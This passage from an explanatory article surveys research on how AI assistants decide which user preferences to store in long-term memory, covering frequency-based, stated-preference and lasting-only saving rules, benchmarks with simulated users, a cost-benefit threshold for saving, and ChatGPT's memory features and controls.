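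In Cahyono's study, a stored line about short, simple answers led models to leave out critical information, but so did requests made within a chat. Adding "Please keep it simple" to the question led every model to omit critical information, as did a separate test in which the user complained twice in the same chat that the answers were too long. The stored line has a longer effect, though, because it applies until somebody removes it, not just for one question or one chat.

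Contrary to Cahyono's expectation, answers were no more complete when the memory recorded that the user worked in the relevant profession, and GPT-5.6 Luna omitted critical information 6 percentage points more often.

### Rules for what to save

A designer can try to prevent mistaken memories with a rule about what counts as a preference. Recent systems use quite different rules.

Yoon and colleagues' test has a model fill in details that users leave out. They count a preference only if a user's past choices support it more often than they conflict with it, and the supporting choices must come from at least two kinds of request, such as restaurants and rental cars. Their memory method, PREFINE, generates a guess about the user after each session and keeps it only if a second check confirms that the whole history supports it.

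When the request itself gave no clues, PREFINE with GPT-5 scored 82 out of 100 if the missing detail had come up repeatedly before, 76 if it had come up once, and 40 if the model had to apply the preference to a detail that had never come up. GPT-5 given only the full history scored 53, 48 and 21. However, the simulated users were designed to have lasting preferences. A rule based on frequency would record that the consultant on a tight travel allowance prefers low prices, when the allowance may be the only reason for choosing them.

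*MAESTRO* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the opposite rule in an assistant that sells cinema tickets. The assistant records a preference when a user states one, but not when she only selects an option, such as by clicking on the nearest cinema. If she writes that she needs the nearest cinema, it records a hard preference, which a booking has to satisfy. If she writes that she would ideally like the nearest one, it records a soft preference.

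This avoids reading too much into a click, but it misses anything users never put into words. In an experiment with 33 people, the full assistant left fewer hard preferences unmet than a version without the preference memory and the features built on it, but it did not make people significantly more likely to complete the task. The memory in *MAESTRO* covers only the current session. A designer who used the same rule for long-term memory would also have to account for how long preferences last, because even a firm preference can be temporary. For example, someone who must be home by ten tonight may have no such limit tomorrow.

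The household robot in *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a rule to save lasting preferences, such as a vegetarian diet, and keep temporary instructions in the current conversation. After the robot finishes, a second process rereads the dialogue for lasting facts it missed. If the user later retracts a preference, the system removes it. The rule draws the right distinction, but a language model still has to apply it, and a request like "Something without meat, please" could come from a vegetarian or from someone who already ate meat that day.

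| Rule | Effect of one request for ANSI C | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Save what recurs more often than its alternatives | Nothing saved until he asks again | Saves habits and long-lasting circumstances as preferences |
| Save what users say they want, not what they select | Saved | Misses unstated preferences and keeps some stated ones too long |
| Save only what is lasting | Depends on the model's judgement | Misjudges requests that don't indicate how long they apply |

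### Tests with simulated users

A system with a good rule still has to work out what the preference is and when it applies. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 756 histories of conversations between simulated users and an assistant. In one, a researcher wants help with a paper. She wants the assistant to stick to classical methods when she writes with Dr Chen, because she and Dr Chen have argued about this before, and to use computational methods when she writes with Dr Park. She never states this as a rule, so the assistant has to infer it from her comments on earlier drafts and apply the right preference when she next mentions either of them.

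Each model read eight earlier conversations and a new request, and then described the preference that the request called for. Kim and colleagues broke the preferences down into separate expectations, about three for each. Suppose a model lists four expectations and two of them are among the user's real three. Its precision is 2/4, or 50 percent, and its recall is 2/3, or 67 percent. The F1 score combines the two:

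$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.67}{0.50 + 0.67} \approx 0.57$$

None of the ten models scored above 60 percent, and most scored below 50. They often failed to recognise which earlier conversations were relevant. The models date from early 2025 or before, so today's would probably do better. The test was easier than real life in one respect, because the simulated users kept commenting until they were fully satisfied, and real users often give up sooner.

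*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer history to test preferences about how an assistant behaves, such as whether it should ask before sending a message. Its four simulated users are based on characters from the television comedies *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with the names changed so that models couldn't rely on having read about them. Each user has 14 kinds of preference, which can differ between work and private life, and goes through 99 sessions over four months. Five preferences change during that time, for example after the assistant sends something too early.

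Memory systems that retrieve relevant passages did no better than having no memory. A system that keeps its notes in files chose the right behaviour more often, but it also applied preferences outside the area of life they were meant for. For example, if a user lets the assistant act alone at work, it might also write to his mother without asking. Even when the model was given the correct preference, it often had trouble departing from its default behaviour.

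Users also reveal what they want when they correct an answer. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, use these corrections without ever putting the preference into words. If a user asks for a shorter answer or a missing step, the model's internal activity differs between its first reply and its revised one. Writing $h_{s}$ for the activity during the first reply in session $s$ and $h'_{s}$ for the activity during the revised reply, the method averages the differences over a user's $S$ sessions:

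$$v = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(h'_s - h_s)$$

It then adds a small multiple of $v$ to the model's activity when the user asks something new. Wang and colleagues average across corrections because a single one may concern only the task, like the request for ANSI C, while a lasting preference should push in the same direction each time.

They tested this on 40 simulated users with 60 conversations each. Another language model, which knew the users' profiles, compared the answers on new topics. The best version raised the Elo rating of the smaller of two models from 1,364 to 1,605. Under the usual Elo formula, that gap corresponds to winning about 80 percent of comparisons.

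Much of this gain may have little to do with the individual user. When the researchers steered the smaller model with a different user's corrections, its rating was only 32 to 72 points lower than with the right user's, which means the version with the right user's corrections would win 55 to 60 percent of comparisons between the two. That test covered just five users, but it suggests that many of the simulated users wanted similar improvements. An average also can't represent preferences that depend on the situation. The corrections from the researcher who works with both Dr Chen and Dr Park would partly cancel out when averaged.

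### Why an assistant might save early

If one conversation is such weak evidence of a lasting preference, an assistant can save fewer wrong preferences by waiting for a second one. Suppose 100 programmers each ask once for ANSI C, and 20 of them always want it. An assistant that saves the preference immediately is right about 20 people and wrong about 80. If it waits until they ask again in another session, and 90 percent of those who always want ANSI C do so but only 10 percent of the others, it saves 18 correct preferences and 8 wrong ones. However, those 18 people had to repeat themselves, and the assistant still has no memory of the preference for the other 2 who always want ANSI C.

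Whether that price is worth paying depends on what is at stake. Let $p$ be the probability that the preference will last, $b$ the benefit of having saved it if it does, and $c$ the harm if it doesn't. Saving is better than forgetting when

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wrong memory does as much harm as a correct one does good, $p$ must exceed 0.5, so the assistant should not save ANSI C after one request. If a wrong memory does only a fifth as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.17, and saving at a probability of 0.2 makes sense.

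For some facts, the benefit of remembering them after a single mention is far larger than the harm. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy. In a later session, the chatbot recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

In their tests of 16 systems, the more common problem was that the system missed such passing remarks. Claude 4.6 Sonnet could later recall a preference or condition 99 percent of the time when a simulated user stated it outright, but only 49 percent of the time when it appeared incidentally in another task. GPT-4o's recall fell from 99 percent to 37 percent. Even the best systems acted on no more than about two thirds of what they could recall, and they did worst on preferences related to health and therapy.

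OpenAI designs ChatGPT's memory partly for the convenience of saving information early. In a post about the current system, launched in June 2026, OpenAI lists three aims: users should have to tell ChatGPT something only once, ChatGPT should follow the preferences they describe, and it should keep up with the passage of time. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT's score on OpenAI's own measure of how well it follows preferences rose from 55.3 percent with the 2025 system to 71.3 percent with the new one.

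ChatGPT's memory used to be a list of separate saved items. Since April 2025 it has also drawn on all of a user's past chats, as OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains. The 2026 version continually rewrites a broader summary in the background. The technology site Thurrott reports that OpenAI made the change partly because the saved items went out of date and could contradict one another. The new system should better handle memories that expire, such as OpenAI's example of a birthday party next Saturday, but a request for ANSI C has no expiry date.

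A visible memory is easier to correct, which lowers the harm $c$ in the formula. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that users can read and edit. It also describes a list of sources that may appear under an answer and show which chat or memory contributed to it. But the summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT can use, and the sources may not include everything that shaped an answer. Users can also choose a temporary chat, which creates no memories.

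If the programmer does find the ANSI C preference, he can tell ChatGPT that it is out of date, edit the entry, or choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to it less but leaves the original chat in place. Deleting only that chat may leave a separate saved memory. To remove the preference completely, he has to delete both, along with any other chats or files that mention it.
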